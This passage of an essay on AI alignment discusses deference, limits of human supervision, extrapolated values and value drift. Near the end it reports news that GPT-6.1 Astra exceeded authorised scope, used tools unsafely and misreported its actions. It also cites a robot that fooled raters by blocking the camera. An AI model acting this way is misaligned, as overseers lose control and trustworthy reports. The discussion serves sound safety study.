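Tallinn and Ngo accept that a delegate won't stop its user from making a series of bad choices. If Jack the smoker asks it to order cigarettes, it may remind him that he wants to quit, but it won't secretly cancel the order. Consultation also takes time. Tallinn and Ngo expect competition to push companies towards systems that don't wait for people, as has already happened to some extent with high-speed trading programs.

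Someone also has to decide whom a deferential system should defer to. Tallinn and Ngo note that a developer wants an assistant to obey users only within its terms of service, and a government wants it to obey them only within the law. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a matter of governance for similar reasons. He asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to align it. A developer could use a model that perfectly predicted Priya, the buyer and the regulator to see where they disagree, but those predictions would not mean that any of them had agreed to let another decide.

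### Five limits on human supervision

The case for human involvement assumes that people can do their jobs well enough to be worth consulting. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks as the focus for a research programme in the cognitive and social sciences. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, led the work. More accurate predictions of what people would say would help with some of these bottlenecks much more than others.

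| Bottleneck | What better prediction of people's verdicts would do |
|---|---|
| Limited attention and throughput | Remove much of it, because predictions take no human time |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | Little, unless the system also shows people what each option would lead to |
| Biased and context-sensitive judgment | Reproduce the bias, unless someone decides which context counts |
| Plural and contested values | Show who disagrees, but not whose view should prevail |
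| Verification limited by expertise | Reproduce the verdict of someone who can't tell whether the work is right |

Limited expertise is the most serious obstacle to people checking an AI system's work. *AI alignment is a human problem* emphasises that AI can solve expert-level problems yet fail in ways people don't expect. A person may be able to confirm that a system has understood her aims but not that its plan achieves them. Priya knows whether she wants a quick sale, but she may not notice a clause in a 90-page contract that makes one unlikely.

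*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes an extreme case, where developers use AI agents to do safety research. Nobody can measure alignment directly, so the agents have to judge what indirect tests imply. The paper argues that human approval doesn't indicate correctness on tasks like this, so training systems on approval is not enough. It also casts doubt on whether existing ways of using AI to help human judges, such as having two systems debate, can properly combine evidence that shares the same error. If ten favourable reports all rely on one flawed test, a judge who counts them as ten separate reasons will be far too confident.

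Voudouris and colleagues want to strengthen human supervision so that it stays reliable when systems surpass unaided experts. Steiner rejected a similar plan, but his alternative doesn't avoid the problem, because even a perfect predictor of people repeats their mistakes.

### Leaving the question to AI or to future people

Some proposals would have AI predict what people would say if they were much better informed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a very advanced system. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would do this for humanity as a whole and identify the wishes that converge.

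This leaves nearly all the extraction of values to the machine. People wouldn't have to agree on a moral theory or answer questions about every possible situation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends this kind of delegation with his principle of epistemic deference. He argues that if a superintelligence is more likely than people to be right on most topics, they should rely on its opinion whenever feasible. Under Tallinn and Ngo's similarly named principle, the AI defers to people instead.

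Someone still has to specify what the AI should extrapolate. Stuart Armstrong argues that people need a theory of what human values are before they can delegate the rest. In ordinary life, what people say, what they do and what they would later regret often roughly agree as measures of their values. But an AI could create conditions people have never experienced, such as a world without poverty, and there these measures might disagree completely. Greater intelligence wouldn't enable the AI to determine which measure its designers meant.

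Checking would be harder still, because people couldn't rely on their present reactions. If the AI announced that humanity's extrapolated wish was to abolish private homes, people's horror might mean that the calculation had failed, or only that they hadn't yet learned enough to agree. Yudkowsky recommends the proposal only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals, so those developers would have to do most of the checking beforehand. Authorisation would also largely consist of one decision, to switch the system on.

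Shah, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, prefers to leave the question to future people. He also favours indirect methods, but doesn't want developers to build an AI with a particular procedure for finding values. In one scenario he describes, developers solve the narrower problem of making an AI that tries to do what its operator wants. Everyone gets such an AI, these AIs end material scarcity, and people then work out together what their society cares about.

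Sammy Martin, whose forum post prompted Shah's comments, replied that leaving the matter to future humans is also a procedure, so people still have to make some decisions about how the delegation works. Shah agreed in the abstract but thought the decision could be as small as doing nothing and accepting whatever humanity later decides. He also suggested that many ways of delegating might turn out well.

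Under Shah's plan, people keep all three jobs and have more time and help to do them. Today's developers wouldn't have to settle what humanity should value, which seems a considerable advantage. But the systems would have to resolve conflicts between their operators long before people settled that question. They would also influence what future people want, so what those people decide would depend partly on choices that developers make now.

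### Values that change, and systems that change them

Even a complete record of people's values would go out of date. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a research workshop outline by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes values as hidden from direct observation, dependent on context and changing over time. Checks on a system's predictions therefore become less useful as they age.

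For example, suppose reviewers check 25 decisions a month for a year and find no errors. If opinions have been stable, those 300 reviews put the error rate below about 1%, as in the pension fund example. If opinions changed a month ago, just the latest 25 reviews still apply, and they show only that the rate is below about 11%. Stopping the reviews would mean assuming that nothing important will change.

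A system might predict the change too. Suppose it confidently predicts that most residents of a town oppose a new road today but will be glad of it in ten years. To decide whether to build the road, somebody still has to decide whether present or future wishes should count for more, and the residents might reasonably insist on making that decision themselves.

Predicting a change is especially awkward if the system can cause it. Tallinn and Ngo cite an experiment in which people rewarded a simulated robot for grasping a ball. It learned to put its claw between the ball and the camera, which made it look as though it had succeeded. The robot changed what people saw without changing their standards. A more capable system could do the same with a selective report or a persuasive argument.

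An AI can influence raters without intending to deceive them. Jain and colleagues gave their raters different kinds of AI help with the 280 hard sentences. When the AI's verdict was wrong, raters working alone were still right 61.5% of the time. Those who saw the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did significantly worse, despite repeated warnings that it could be mistaken. Those who saw only search results and quoted evidence were right 64.0% of the time, about the same as without help. When the AI was right, seeing only this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%.

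Combining AI ratings with the majority verdicts of people who saw the evidence reached 91.3% accuracy. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed, because they opened that round to people who had taken part before. In a later round, raters had improved so much that the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. A developer therefore can't permanently fix how much to show the people who check a system.

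This experiment had reference answers, so the researchers could tell when AI help misled someone. No reference answer shows whether Priya has learned something from her assistant or simply gone along with it. Asking for her verdict before she sees the prediction keeps the prediction from influencing it, but months of the assistant's advice may already have shaped what she wants.

Steiner's predicted committee can't be bribed or pressured, because no real members are present, but a misleading proposal can still sway it. If a slanted argument would win over the real committee, an accurate prediction will show that, and the AI can try a huge number of versions of the argument without anyone noticing. Real members might compare notes, talk to outsiders or become suspicious after repeated attempts.

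### Knowing what someone wants and doing it

All these methods aim to give a system an accurate picture of what people want, but a system can have that picture and still act against it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond the tasks testers had authorised without checking back for further instructions. In some tests, it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

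Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, and that it sometimes used outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An agent needs some persistence to be useful, but that persistence can also lead it to break limits its user meant to enforce.

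The reports don't establish whether GPT-6.1 Astra recognised those limits and ignored them or misunderstood them. Better elicitation could help with a misunderstanding but not with disregard. The evidence about GPT-6 Astra is more direct. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, the earlier model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

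Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the behaviour and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour, while keeping the same base model for future versions. Rewarding a model for staying within its scope may work, but the people or programs that give the rewards have to know what it did. Inaccurate reports from the model make it harder to check its actions as well as to authorise them. Developers need records of those actions that don't depend on the model's own account.

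Asking permission for everything isn't practical either. Suppose Priya's assistant takes 1,000 small actions a day and is 99% sure that she would approve each one. If those odds are right and it never asks, it will do about ten things a day that she would have refused. If it always asks and she takes 20 seconds to approve each action, she will spend more than five and a half hours a day on approvals.

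She can save most of that time by giving permission in advance. She might let the assistant answer routine questions from buyers and negotiate any price above £300,000, but require her signature for a sale. Software outside the assistant could enforce the signature requirement by refusing to send a contract she hasn't signed, whatever the assistant predicts about her. Limits such as "routine questions" are harder to enforce this way because they require judgment, so she has to rely on the assistant to recognise where its permission ends and stop there, which is where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.
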